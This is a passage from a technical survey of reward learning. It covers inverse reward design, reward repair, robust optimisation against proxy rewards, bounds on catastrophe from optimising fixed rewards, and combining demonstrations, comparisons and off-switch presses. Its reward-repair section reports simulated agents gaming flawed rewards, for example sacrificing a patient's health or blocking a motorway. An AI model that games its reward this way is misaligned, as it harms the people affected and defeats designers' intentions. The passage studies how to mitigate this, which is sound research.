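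The robot looked for situations that produced disagreement among the objectives it still considered possible. Its present plan is often wrong in such situations, so the current reward tended to fail in the ones it proposed, even though the robot was not looking for failures as such. The difficult environments, crowded with cars and obstacles, were repetitive, and earlier rewards had often already worked in them.

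In the study with 14 robotics experts, some of the most useful environments the robot proposed involved none of the seven kinds of violation that He and Dragan counted. In several, the car narrowly avoided a crash. A program that searched only for violations would have missed these cases, though the car was clearly not driving as the expert wanted. The experts also rated the car's behaviour worse in the proposed environments than in the ones chosen for difficulty, which suggests that the robot had found real gaps in their rewards.

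If the designer discovers that she needs a new feature, such as lava, she can add it, but the robot then has to recompute its posterior from every reward she has written, with the extra weight included. The robot can also only propose environments its simulator can produce. He and Dragan say that the method works best when the development environments cover everything the robot will later meet. If nobody has put lava in the simulator, the robot will never propose an environment that contains it, and the designer has to rely on caution again.

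### Repairing the written reward

Other methods distrust the written reward without inferring a posterior from it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a correction g, which a neural network learns from comparisons:

corrected reward = written reward + g

The program trains an agent on the current corrected reward. A person then compares its trajectories with those of a reference policy, which is some existing way of doing the task, not necessarily a good one. The program updates g and trains the agent again. It chooses g to minimise

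preference loss + λ₁·L₁ + λ₂·L₂

The preference loss is small when the corrected reward predicts the person's answers under the Bradley-Terry formula. L₁ is the average of g(ξ₁)² + g(ξ₂)² over the pairs that the written reward ranks correctly, so it discourages changes where the written reward seems to work. L₂ is the average of g² for the trajectory that the person preferred, over the pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly.

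Suppose the person prefers the detour, but the written reward gives it −6 and the shortcut −2. The program could add more than 4 points to the detour or subtract more than 4 from the shortcut. L₂ penalises the first option. It also discourages changes to the dirt steps, because the detour consists of them, so the correction falls mostly on the lava step. L₂ reflects an assumption that written rewards usually fail by giving too much reward to bad behaviour, which the researchers say is true of most known examples of reward hacking. λ₁ and λ₂ shrink each round so that the comparisons can eventually outweigh this assumption.

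The researchers tested the method in four simulated environments with known flaws in the written reward:

| Environment | What is wrong with the written reward | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | It omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected |
| Glucose | It puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
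| Traffic Control | It rewards average speed | Blocks a motorway entrance with self-driving cars |
| Tomato garden | Tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and leaves some tomatoes dry |

After two rounds of corrections, the repaired rewards led to substantially better behaviour than every alternative in three of the four environments. In the fourth, Traffic Control, repair only matched a method that learns a reward from comparisons alone. Repair significantly beat every alternative in at least one round in each environment except Traffic Control, and it ended up better than the reference policy in all four. Without the two extra terms in the loss, results were worse and less stable.

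These averages come from only three training runs per method, and a computer generated the comparisons from the true reward using the Bradley-Terry formula, which the method also assumes. The supporting theory only partly makes up for these limits. One set of guarantees covers a version with extra exploration that the experiments did not use. Another shows that the agent is at least as good as the reference policy once its behaviour stops changing, but it assumes that people judge trajectories by regret and never make mistakes.

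Reward repair also requires the agent to make a mistake before anyone can correct it. The correction for lava comes from a comparison in which a trajectory crosses lava, which is fine in a simulator but not in a real garden. Once the comparisons stop, the agent optimises the repaired reward as if it were the true objective. When the researchers trained agents on it for longer, performance held steady or improved in Traffic Control and Pandemic, but eventually got worse in Glucose. Further optimisation can still exploit errors that no comparison has corrected.

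### Guarding against every correlated reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* needs neither a training environment nor a person to answer questions. It assumes that the written reward and the true one have a correlation of r over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Many possible true rewards fit this description, and the agent looks for the policy that does best under the worst of them. The worst case has an exact formula:

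worst case = r·W − √(1 − r²) · √(D − W²)

W is the policy's average written reward, scaled so that the reference policy's written reward has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how differently the two policies divide their time among states and actions.

If r is 1, the second term vanishes and the agent takes the written reward literally. If r is 0, the written reward is useless and the agent does best to copy the reference policy, which always scores 0. For values in between, the agent departs from the reference policy only if the gain is large enough. A policy with W = 2 and D = 5 scores 1.36 when r is 0.9, but −0.12 when r is 0.4, so copying is better at the lower value. A policy with the same written reward but a D of 20 scores only 0.06 even when r is 0.9.

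This score is provably a lower bound on how much the policy improves on the reference policy in true reward, measured in standard deviations. The proof requires that the true reward has the assumed correlation and that the policy never does anything the reference policy never does. If the policy does something the reference policy never does, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward could be. So if the reference policy has never crossed lava, the robot should avoid lava completely. The reference policy thus plays much the same role as the training environment in inverse reward design, and it likewise keeps the robot from reaching the pot of gold.

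The researchers acknowledge that such a broad set of rewards can make the agent too cautious. In a second version, they consider only weighted sums of known features. This version also shows which weights would hurt the policy most, which a designer can use to improve her written reward. But it lost some of its advantage when the true reward included features outside the known set.

They tested the first version in the four environments above and in a fifth, which trains a language model, with five runs each. They left the second version out of Glucose and the language-model environment, where the rewards depend on a single feature. The main rival method treats a single written reward as correct but penalises the agent for departing from the reference policy. The new methods had better worst-case scores and roughly competitive true rewards. They optimise the worst case directly, so their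 advantage there is weaker evidence than it sounds. The scores also exclude trajectories that went where the reference policy never had, which are the cases where the guarantee fails. The researchers reported separately how often this happened.

Choosing r is another weak point, because a designer who doesn't know the true reward also doesn't know its correlation with the written one. The researchers say there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case score. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 in Traffic Control to 0.9 in Glucose.

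### What optimising a fixed reward can lead to

Writing a better reward may not be enough to avoid these problems. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives conditions under which a very capable agent would need an impractical amount of information about the true reward to be safe. The paper considers rewards that depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment well enough to find the policy with the highest written reward.

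The paper defines a catastrophe as an expected result below a threshold V, which lies between the results of two agents. The first agent knows nothing about the environment or the reward, so it achieves little but does little harm. The paper's example is a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. The second agent knows the environment perfectly but optimises an arbitrary reward, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

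The main theorem puts a lower limit on how many bits of information the written reward must contain about the true one if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) · KL(V, b)

Here b is slightly above the expected true reward from optimising an arbitrary reward. KL(V, b) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one landing heads with probability V and the other with probability b, and it grows as b approaches zero. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is small, any single good outcome the designer specifies will probably be out of reach, so she has to provide many alternatives.

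With V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the divergence is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the written reward needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes. That is a lot to write by hand, but not astronomical. The paper calls the requirement prohibitive because of its estimates for realistic cases. For a program that maintains a company's software, the researchers suppose that specifying one acceptable outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer would need to specify millions or billions of such outcomes.

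The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the true reward of any other. This assumption fails in the garden, because learning the weight of a lava step tells the robot something about every route with lava on it. If a few weights captured what the owner wanted, a few numbers would be enough to specify it. A second theorem allows the agent to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups, and gives the same formula with p defined over groups. The researchers argue that p could still be tiny. The result depends on this, because if the designer could describe one broad group of acceptable outcomes that the agent can almost always reach, such as "the robot stays in the shed and touches nothing", p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to about 2.3 bits. A robot that uses its initial state as a reference point relies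 on an outcome of this kind.

Caution alone doesn't exempt a robot from the theorem. In the garden, where routes involve no chance, a route's worst score over a fixed set of objectives is itself a fixed reward. A robot that maximises this score is therefore optimising a fixed reward, even though it treats the designer's original reward as evidence.

The paper's last theorem is more encouraging. However little information the written reward contains, some combination of written reward and limit on optimisation will do better than the ignorant but harmless agent, as long as the harmless policies are not all equally good. The limit keeps the agent close to those policies, much as the penalty in the previous method keeps it close to a reference policy. The theorem proves that a suitable limit exists but does not show the designer how to find it.

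All three theorems concern a reward that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. They don't cover an agent that keeps updating its objective by watching people, asking them questions or accepting corrections as it works. The researchers suggest such updating as a possible solution but don't establish when it would be enough.

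## Using several kinds of evidence together

After a few months of work, a robot may have collected most of these kinds of evidence. Its designer wrote a reward function, and its owner demonstrated a route, compared two others, and pushed the robot away from a vase or switched it off. If all of this is evidence about the same true objective, the robot should be able to combine it.

Jeon and colleagues pool it by multiplication. If the pieces of evidence c₁ to cₙ are independent of one another given the true reward r, then

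P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) · P(c₂ | r) · … · P(cₙ | r)

Each factor is the choice formula with its own choice set, grounding and β. Suppose the robot asks the garden's owner to compare routes A and B, and she picks A. At β = 1, she is 7.4 times as likely to give this answer if her grass weight is −3 than if it is −1. She has also written a reward with a grass weight of −3 when she could have written −1, which again gives odds of 7.4 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 55 to 1, so the probability of −3 rises from 0.50 to 0.98.

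Multiplying also determines how much each kind of evidence counts, given the βs. Other methods add up a separate penalty for each kind, so a programmer has to decide how many comparisons are worth one demonstration. *MAVRL* uses the product and needs no such decision. But the β for each kind still affects how much that kind counts, whether a programmer sets it or a program estimates it.

### When two pieces of evidence share a mistake

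The two pieces of evidence in the garden are independent only if nothing besides the true reward links them. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the owner wrongly believes someone has just reseeded the lawn. In that case she favours the path every time, whatever her usual grass weight. A robot that allows for this possibility learns much less from agreement:

| Pieces of evidence that favour the path | Probability of −3, assuming independence | Probability of −3, allowing for the shared mistake |
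|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.88 |

The third piece of evidence adds nothing because the mistaken belief explains all three choices of the path at least as well as a strong dislike of wheel marks does. To avoid counting the same belief three times, the robot needs evidence that the mistake would not affect, such as a comparison in another garden.

### Three kinds of feedback for one arm

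Jeon and colleagues illustrate the combination with a simulated robot arm whose reward has three weights, for efficiency, distance from a person and distance from a table. They start with 1,371 candidate settings of the weights and treat each piece of feedback as a constraint, as if the person never made mistakes.

The designer first writes a reward that gives all three features the same weight. This reward produces the right movement in two training environments, which rules out every candidate that would score a different movement higher there. Many candidates remain, and they lead to different movements in two test environments, some of which bring the arm too close to the person.

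Next, the robot shows the person a movement that gives up efficiency to stay close to the table, and she improves it. Her improvement rules out candidates that would give up a lot of efficiency for this. Finally, she compares two movements and picks the more efficient one. Every remaining candidate favours the correct movement in all four environments.

This example illustrates the approach but doesn't test it, because the researchers knew the true weights and chose feedback consistent with them. The remaining candidates might also still lead to different behavior in a fifth environment. But the example shows why it makes sense to use the written reward first, because it rules out a large share of the possibilities at once and the other two kinds of feedback can then narrow down the rest.

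*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that two kinds of evidence together leave less ambiguity about the reward than either alone if each can settle something the other leaves open. In the garden, a choice between routes A and B constrains the grass weight but not the worth of reaching the gate. If the owner watches the robot set off along the dirt path and doesn't press the off switch, this constrains the worth of reaching the gate but not the grass weight. However, the paper finds that most kinds of evidence have similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggests collecting evidence in several environments as well.

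### Which kind to ask for

If the robot can choose what to ask for, it can compare kinds of feedback by information gain. Bıyık and colleagues used this measure to choose between comparisons. Jeon and colleagues use it to choose between kinds of feedback, and note that the robot can also account for how much of the person's time each kind takes.

Suppose the grass weight is either −3 or −1 and the gate is worth either 1 point or 10, with all four combinations equally likely. The owner never makes mistakes. If the robot asks her to demonstrate what it should do from the shed, she stays there when the gate is worth 1. When it is worth 10, she takes the path or the lawn, depending on the grass weight. The demonstration gives 1.5 bits on average, while a comparison of routes A and B gives 1 bit, so the robot should ask for the demonstration.

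If she stays in the shed, the robot learns that the gate is worth 1 but still has no information about the grass. A second demonstration from the shed would yield 0 bits, because she would stay there again. The comparison would still yield 1 bit, so the robot should ask for it next.

Jeon and colleagues found the same order in simulated gridworlds where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. The robot could ask ten questions in four of the worlds. The researchers then measured how much true reward it lost in four others, averaged over 50 true rewards. Demonstrations narrowed the possibilities quickly but soon added little information, while comparisons worked more slowly and eventually provided more. A robot that could use both lost less reward than one with only demonstrations, and needed fewer questions to reach that level than one with only comparisons. This supports starting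 with demonstrations and fine-tuning with comparisons, as two earlier systems did for motion planning and Atari games.

The simulated person never made mistakes, and a demonstration and a comparison each counted as one question. The selection rule also favoured demonstrations slightly, because it scored them by how many candidate rewards they would leave on average, but scored comparisons by the worst case. A robot that took the person's time into account might switch to comparisons sooner.

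### Why comparisons can go further

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (July 2026) proves that in a single environment, unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward more than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or stops. This seems at first to contradict the order above.

In the garden example, an owner who never makes mistakes would take route A every time, so her first demonstration shows that the grass weight is −2 or lower, and further demonstrations add nothing. The robot can learn more by asking her to compare route B with a roundabout route of six dirt steps. She would never take either, but her answer shows whether the grass weight is above or below −3.

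The proof generalises this. If the person never makes mistakes, every demonstration, correction or stop amounts to one or more comparisons. Someone who can compare any two trajectories can supply all of these comparisons and others, including rankings of two bad trajectories or of two that start in different places. The proof also assumes that the robot learns something new from at least one of the extra rankings. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but the assumption is mild in most environments.

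The proof concerns what the robot can learn from unlimited feedback, so it is compatible with asking for demonstrations first. One demonstration supplies many rankings. The paper's own test with limited feedback used a small gridworld and randomly chosen queries. Demonstrations left the fewest rewards still possible at every number of queries tested, from 1 to 20. Comparisons did nearly as well by 15 queries, while corrections and stops levelled off with many more rewards still possible. Jeon and colleagues' robot probably benefited from comparisons sooner because it chose which ones to ask for.

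The ranking also depends on the environment. In gridworlds with lava, randomly chosen stops taught the robot more than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops tended to come just before the robot entered lava, whereas two random trajectories rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

### What the choice of feedback reveals

When a person can choose among several kinds of feedback, rather than giving the kind the robot asks for, her choice is also evidence. Jeon and colleagues call this choice the meta-choice. For example, Milli describes a person who switches a robot off if it is about to do something disastrous, but tries to correct it if the mistake is less serious.

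They model it with a second choice formula:

P(kind i | r) = exp(β₀ · Vᵢ(r)) / Σ exp(β₀ · Vⱼ(r))

Here Vᵢ(r) is the average reward the person would achieve with feedback of kind i, and the sum runs over all the kinds available to her. β₀ measures how carefully she chooses between them. The robot multiplies this probability by the usual probability of the feedback she gave.

Suppose the garden robot is about to cross a flower bed where it is two steps wide, and reaching the gate is worth 4 points. The owner can use the off switch, which is worth 0 if she presses it, or push the robot to a spot where the bed is one step wide. She presses the switch. The robot considers three weights for a flower step, which start out equally likely, and both β and β₀ are 1:

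| Weight of a flower step | Worth of carrying on | Worth of a push to the narrow spot | Probability from the press alone | Probability with the meta-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| −3 | −2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| −6 | −8 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The press alone hardly distinguishes a weight of −3 from one of −6, because stopping is clearly better than carrying on in both cases. But if the weight were −3, a push to the narrow spot would have been better than stopping. She didn't push, which suggests that even one step on the flowers is too much.

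Jeon and colleagues simulated this in a gridworld with lava. In one layout, every possible correction led through the lava, so the best choice was to switch the robot off. A robot that took the meta-choice into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, the best choice was to correct the robot, and it inferred from this that reaching the goal was worth the trouble. In both layouts, this robot lost less reward in new environments than one that ignored the meta-choice, and its advantage grew with β₀.

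The robot in those tests knew β₀. In another simulation, with 50 true rewards, the researchers gave it the wrong value. The error did little harm if the simulated person chose the kind of feedback with at least moderate care. If she chose at random and the robot assumed she had chosen carefully, the error badly distorted its beliefs and it lost much more reward. In the flower bed example, such a robot would assign a probability of 0.80 to −6 when the evidence supports only 0.50. Jeon and colleagues therefore suggest dropping the assumption of careful choice for people who seem to choose poorly.

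It may be hard to tell who these people are. Someone may press the switch because it is in her pocket and the robot is heavy. The researchers note that the model could include effort, but they left it out of their simulations and have no data on how real people choose.

### Four kinds of feedback in simulation

*MAVRL* tests more broadly whether combining feedback helps. It infers one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops in six simulated environments. Three are small grids, and the others involve swinging up a two-part pendulum, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. *MAVRL* then trains an agent on the inferred reward and scores that agent by the true reward. A random agent scores 0, and an agent trained on the true reward scores about 100.

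Demonstrations made the robot confident about the reward along the demonstrated route but left it uncertain elsewhere. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but sometimes led the robot to overestimate the reward in cells that trajectories often crossed on the way to the goal. The robot learned where the goal was from ratings and which places to avoid from stops.

Combining all four kinds of evidence gave the best or nearly the best result in four of the six environments. The exceptions were the pendulum and the spacecraft, where demonstrations alone scored 115.7. In one grid, adding stops to demonstrations raised the score from 95.0 to 100.0. Inferring a single reward worked much better than learning a separate reward from each kind of evidence and averaging them. The separate rewards can have different scales, so their average may not mean much.

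A robot with four kinds of feedback also has more feedback in total, which could explain the improvement. To check, the researchers fixed the total at 64 pieces, or 256 for the spacecraft, and divided it among the kinds in use. According to the paper, combinations matched or beat the best single kind in the pendulum, pole and spacecraft tasks, although no combination quite reached 115.7 for the spacecraft. But in the grids, using only one informative kind often worked better than dividing the total among several, and the best combinations were pairs.

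Even this test may overstate how well the combinations work. The program searched for the best way to divide the budget by checking the agents' scores on the true reward, which nobody could do in practice. The budget also counts pieces of feedback instead of effort, so a demonstration of a whole landing counts the same as a single rating.

The evidence that mixing kinds of feedback protects against bad data is stronger. The researchers corrupted one kind at a time without adjusting the model to account for it, for example by making the simulated person's comparisons almost random. In the two grids the paper discusses in detail, the robot that learned from all four kinds kept at least 90 per cent of its normal score when the comparisons, ratings or stops were corrupted. Robots that learned only from the corrupted kind sometimes kept as little as 10 per cent.

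Demonstrations were the exception. When they were corrupt, the robot with all four kinds kept only 38 to 50 per cent of its score, about the same as when everything was corrupt. These figures come from ten runs each and vary a lot between runs, but the gap between demonstrations and the other kinds is large. The product formula suggests this happens because evidence that the robot trusts too much can outweigh everything else. Suppose the garden robot assumes a β of 10 for walks, and the owner absent-mindedly crosses the lawn once. This walk favours a grass weight of −1 over −3 by about 485 million to one, and the robot would need ten comparisons at β = 1 to cancel it.

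### Larger tests and real people

In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), Metz, Geiszl and colleagues compared six kinds of simulated feedback in ten environments, most of which involved walking, swimming or driving. They trained a separate reward model on each kind, with 10,000 pieces of feedback per model. In three environments, agents trained with some kinds of feedback performed as well as an expert. In others, such as a swimming task and one with a four-legged walker, agents trained with the learned rewards did much worse than those trained with the true reward.

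Descriptions generally did best, both as scores and as comparisons between two descriptions, though demonstrations did best in the swimming task. The program produced these descriptions by sorting situations into 10,000 groups and reporting the average true reward of each group, which is very different from a person remarking "I hate wheel marks on my lawn". No person could provide that many accurate numbers, so the result is weak evidence of how well descriptions from people would work.

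Tests with people are rarer. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) ran a user study of a method for learning from people who teach a robot physically. They assume that whatever the person does is meant to improve the robot's behaviour. The robot makes slightly altered versions of her demonstration, correction or preferred trajectory, and trains a reward model to score hers above them. People can therefore use whichever kind of feedback they like. But if her demonstration is shaky, some altered versions may be better than the original, and the robot would wrongly learn to score them lower. According to *MAVRL*, the weight of each kind of feedback also depends on design choices, such as how often the program samples it.

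The largest application to real people, in Milli's thesis, is to a recommender system instead of a robot. People on Twitter like, click on, share and reply to posts, but none of these actions is a reliable sign that they value what they see. Milli assumes that one rare signal, such as pressing "don't show me this", is reliable, and uses it to learn how the other actions relate to value. She applied this model to millions of Twitter users, but checked only qualitatively whether it captured what they valued. A robot could perhaps treat a person pressing its off switch as the reliable signal, and use it to learn what a frown or a light push means.

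### When the designer and the user disagree

So far the written reward and the other evidence have come from the same person. A real garden robot would probably get its reward function from a designer at the manufacturer and its corrections from the owner. Suppose the designer writes a grass weight of −1, and the owner pushes the robot off her lawn. If the written weight favors −1 by 7.4 to 1 and the push favors −3 by the same odds, they cancel, and the probability of −3 returns to 0.50. A second push would raise it to 0.88.

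Some conflicts between a written reward and a correction disappear when both are treated as evidence about the true objective. If the designer's training garden had no flower beds, her reward provides no evidence about flowers, so it doesn't conflict with the owner pushing the robot away from them.

Other conflicts remain. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may be saying it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but keep giving in. Either way, the robot has misread at least one kind of evidence. If it multiplies the likelihoods anyway, every candidate reward will be very improbable given one source or the other. The posterior then favors whichever candidate is least improbable, and the researchers expect the result to be garbage.

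They propose that the robot become less certain instead. Suppose Alice tells her assistant to book the shortest flight, but she has usually bought cheap ones. The options are a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 and a one-hour flight for $9. The assistant should keep some probability on rewards that favour each of the four flights, including the two in the middle, and ask her before it books.

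A robot this uncertain can still get some work done. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that it start on a plan but stop before any action that would rule out what the person may turn out to want. They measure the damage from an action by

impact = average over candidate rewards of max(Q(wait) − Q(action), 0)

where Q is the best total reward still possible after waiting or acting. Suppose the written reward implies that cutting the hedge is worth 5 points and the owner's corrections imply that it is worth −5, and the robot considers both equally likely. Fetching the shears has an impact of 0. Cutting has an impact of 2.5, because under the second reward the robot could have avoided a loss of 5 points by waiting. The robot should therefore fetch the shears and ask before it cuts.

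The robot should doubt its sources only up to a point. If both sources favour using soap on the dishes, it shouldn't have to ask about soap. But if both are wrong and it doesn't ask, it will never find out. Krasheninnikov and colleagues regard this trade-off as unavoidable. They designed their method for combining two rewards to strike a balance, but tested it only in a toy environment.

This approach treats the designer and the user as two sources of evidence about one objective, but sometimes they want different things. The manufacturer of a self-driving car may want it to keep its distance from cyclists even if the passenger is in a hurry. Multiplying likelihoods would then favor whoever gives more feedback, so a passenger who corrects the car every day would eventually override the manufacturer. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to users takes control away from designers.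 They think this may be desirable for a home robot but not for a car, where designers may need to fix some constraints in advance.

A designer can impose a constraint through the prior. If she gives zero probability to every reward under which the car drives close to cyclists, no amount of feedback can raise that probability, because zero times any likelihood is still zero. This protects cyclists from an impatient passenger, but it also prevents the car's users from correcting a mistake in the constraint through feedback.

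## What happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong

To use a push, a sentence or a written reward as evidence, a robot needs a model of the person behind it. The model has to specify how reliable she is, what else she could have done, why she did it and what she might care about. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the formulas still produce a posterior, and it can show just as little uncertainty as a correct one.

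### The wrong β

Suppose the garden robot assumes that its owner has a β of 3. She takes the dirt path once, and the robot becomes 99.8 per cent sure that her grass weight is −3 and not −1. If her β is really 0.5, it should be only 73 per cent sure. The error matters most when she slips. With a β of 0.5 and a grass weight of −3, she crosses the lawn on 27 per cent of her walks. If the robot sees one of those walks first, it becomes 99.8 per cent sure that her grass weight is −1.

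Watching her for longer doesn't fix this if the grass weight can be any number. She keeps to the path 73 per cent of the time, and if the robot assumes a β of 3, a weight of −2.17 best explains her choices. If the path then grows to five steps, the robot crosses the lawn, even though her true weight is −3 and she would rather it kept to the path.

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimate β separately for each kind of feedback instead of fixing it in advance. They tell a person which reward to pursue, collect her feedback, and find the β that makes this feedback most probable. The robot then uses that β to infer a reward it doesn't know. In simulated gridworlds, they calibrated on five pieces of feedback for each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. When the simulated person was very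 unreliable, the fitted β gave significantly better results than a β of 1, and its results were about as good as those from the true β.

A β that was too high did more harm than one that was too low, so Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side. This is sensible when the robot has five pieces of feedback and mainly has to avoid overconfidence, but it is less safe when the robot has a lot of feedback. If the owner's β is 3 and the robot assumes 0.5, it eventually infers a grass weight of −8 from her near-perfect record, and would take a path of 15 steps to avoid two steps of lawn. Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that if a person never errs, the true reward is always among the best explanations of her choices, whatever β the robot assumes. The proof ignores the denominator of the choice formula, and the garden is a counterexample, because a walk along the path always fits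 a grass weight of −10 slightly better than −3, even if the true weight is −3.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested their method with seven people, who gave comparisons and demonstrations in a gridworld with deliberately slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because a robot that overestimates how reliable someone's demonstrations are keeps asking for them.

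The same study qualifies the advice to begin with demonstrations and fine-tune with comparisons. When the person was unreliable, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, even if her β was the same for both. A person can demonstrate any behavior, so a careless one will often give a demonstration that reveals little. In a comparison, the robot can limit her choice to two options that are both relevant to what it needs to learn.

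### Mistakes that are not random

β describes a person whose errors are random, but many human errors are systematic. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, who judged an experience by its most intense moment, or who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A fitted β helped with the first two biases and did nothing for the third. Even where it helped, a robot that knew the exact bias often did much better. For some levels of short-sightedness, the formula with a fitted β matched the behaviour almost perfectly and the robot still inferred the wrong reward, because other rewards matched it equally well.

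*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared robots that knew a simulated person's bias with robots that assumed she was noisily rational. The wrong assumption harmed the robots' inferences far more than the choice of bias did. In one of the paper's gridworlds, a short-sighted person can see the reward at the bottom of the grid but not the one at the top, so she goes to the bottom. Because the robot assumes she compared the two, it concludes that the top reward can't be much larger.

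### The wrong choice set

The short-sighted person never considered the top reward, so we can also say the robot was wrong about the person's choice set, meaning the options they chose between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

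In the garden, suppose a van that the robot can't see blocks the dirt path. The owner has to cross the lawn, either straight over in two steps or the long way round in four, and she goes straight over. The robot thinks she rejected the path, so at β = 1 the probability of a grass weight of −3 falls from 0.50 to 0.12. If the robot had left the path out of her choice set, the probability would have risen slightly, to 0.53, because someone who minds walking on the lawn is a little more likely to take the shorter way across it.

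Freedman and colleagues sort such errors by whether the best option was open to the person and by how the robot's list of options differs from hers. They tested each combination with 24 pairs of randomly generated lists in gridworlds with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. Regret is how much less true reward the robot earns than one with the right list, so negative regret means the error helped.

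| Was the best option open to her? | The robot's list, compared with hers | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The first two rows mirror each other exactly because, if the person would pick the same option from either list, swapping her list with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. When both orders are equally likely, the average loss is zero. This cancellation applies to a robot whose errors fall in both directions equally often, but not to one whose programmer always forgets the same options.

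The last row includes the van case. The best option, the path, was only on the robot's list, and the long way round was only on hers. Her choice was therefore the best option on her list but the worst on the robot's, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth. The average regret of 2.06 comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points, while the median was zero in every row.

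Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of options, since a list that contains all of hers is likely to include something worse than what she chose. In the garden this barely helps. Adding the long way round to the robot's list raises the probability of −3 only from 0.12 to 0.13, because the list still includes the path, which she appears to have rejected. The robot has to find out about the van. It gets a clear warning only if she does something that isn't on its list, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it then fall back on some safe behaviour.

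The simulated people chose perfectly from lists of options that were mostly random. The one list based on a plausible human habit led to poor results. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, since most people assume a goal is meant to be reached, while the robot also considered routes that never reached it. She had to cross some lava to get there, and the robot took this as a preference, which led to a loss of 0.67 points.

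### Is she teaching or just walking?

Someone who knows a robot is watching may act differently in order to teach it. Suppose the path and the lawn route are equally long. An owner who doesn't mind the robot on her grass takes each route half the time when she is just going to the gate. If she is teaching, she crosses the lawn to show that crossing it is allowed.

Now the robot sees her take the path. If it assumes she is simply walking, the probability that grass is allowed falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If it assumes she is teaching, the probability falls to zero, since a teacher who allowed grass would have shown it. A robot that wrongly assumes she is walking learns too little, while one that wrongly assumes she is teaching can become certain that grass is forbidden when it is allowed.

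Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that this asymmetry holds for any task. They call a human "literal" if she pursues the objective directly and a robot "literal" if it assumes that she does, which is different from reading a written reward literally. A literal robot does at least as well with a human who is teaching as a robot that assumes teaching does with a literal human. The proof first notes that teaching is, by definition, at least as helpful to a literal robot as literal behavior is. It then uses the fact that no robot does better with a literal human than a literal robot does.

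An experiment then used demonstrations from 60 people in a gridworld where each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points. Some participants were only collecting points, while others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and earned a bonus from the learner's score. As the proof predicts, the robot that assumed people were teaching did worst with those who were only collecting points. But it did slightly worse than the other robot even with people who were trying to teach, although that difference was not significant.

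One reason is that the model of a teacher was the better fit for only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mix, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching dropped by ten percentage points to 90 per cent, which would still have left it ahead. The rest of the gap must come from unidentified differences between real teachers and the model.

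Making a robot's model of the person more accurate can make its conclusions about the person's objective worse if its other assumptions are still wrong. Milli and Dragan tried a model that predicted people better, and the robot's inferences did not improve. Their small example shows why this can happen. A person has one of two objectives. One behaviour occurs only under the first, another only under the second, and a third, ambiguous behaviour occurs under both. In the example's nine observations, one model matches the frequency of every behaviour exactly, and a second badly overstates how common the ambiguous behaviour is under the second objective. Yet the second model assigns a higher probability to the true objectives, 0.148 against 0.125. (The paper misprints the first figure, but its conclusion stands.) The second model does better because the prior wrongly treats the two objectives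 as equally common, and the model's own error happens to offset that one.

### When no feature explains the push

A robot can also lack the feature that the person cares about. If someone twists a cup upright and the robot represents only height, it will interpret the correction as evidence about height. Keeping a posterior over weights doesn't prevent this error, because every candidate objective leaves out the cup's orientation.

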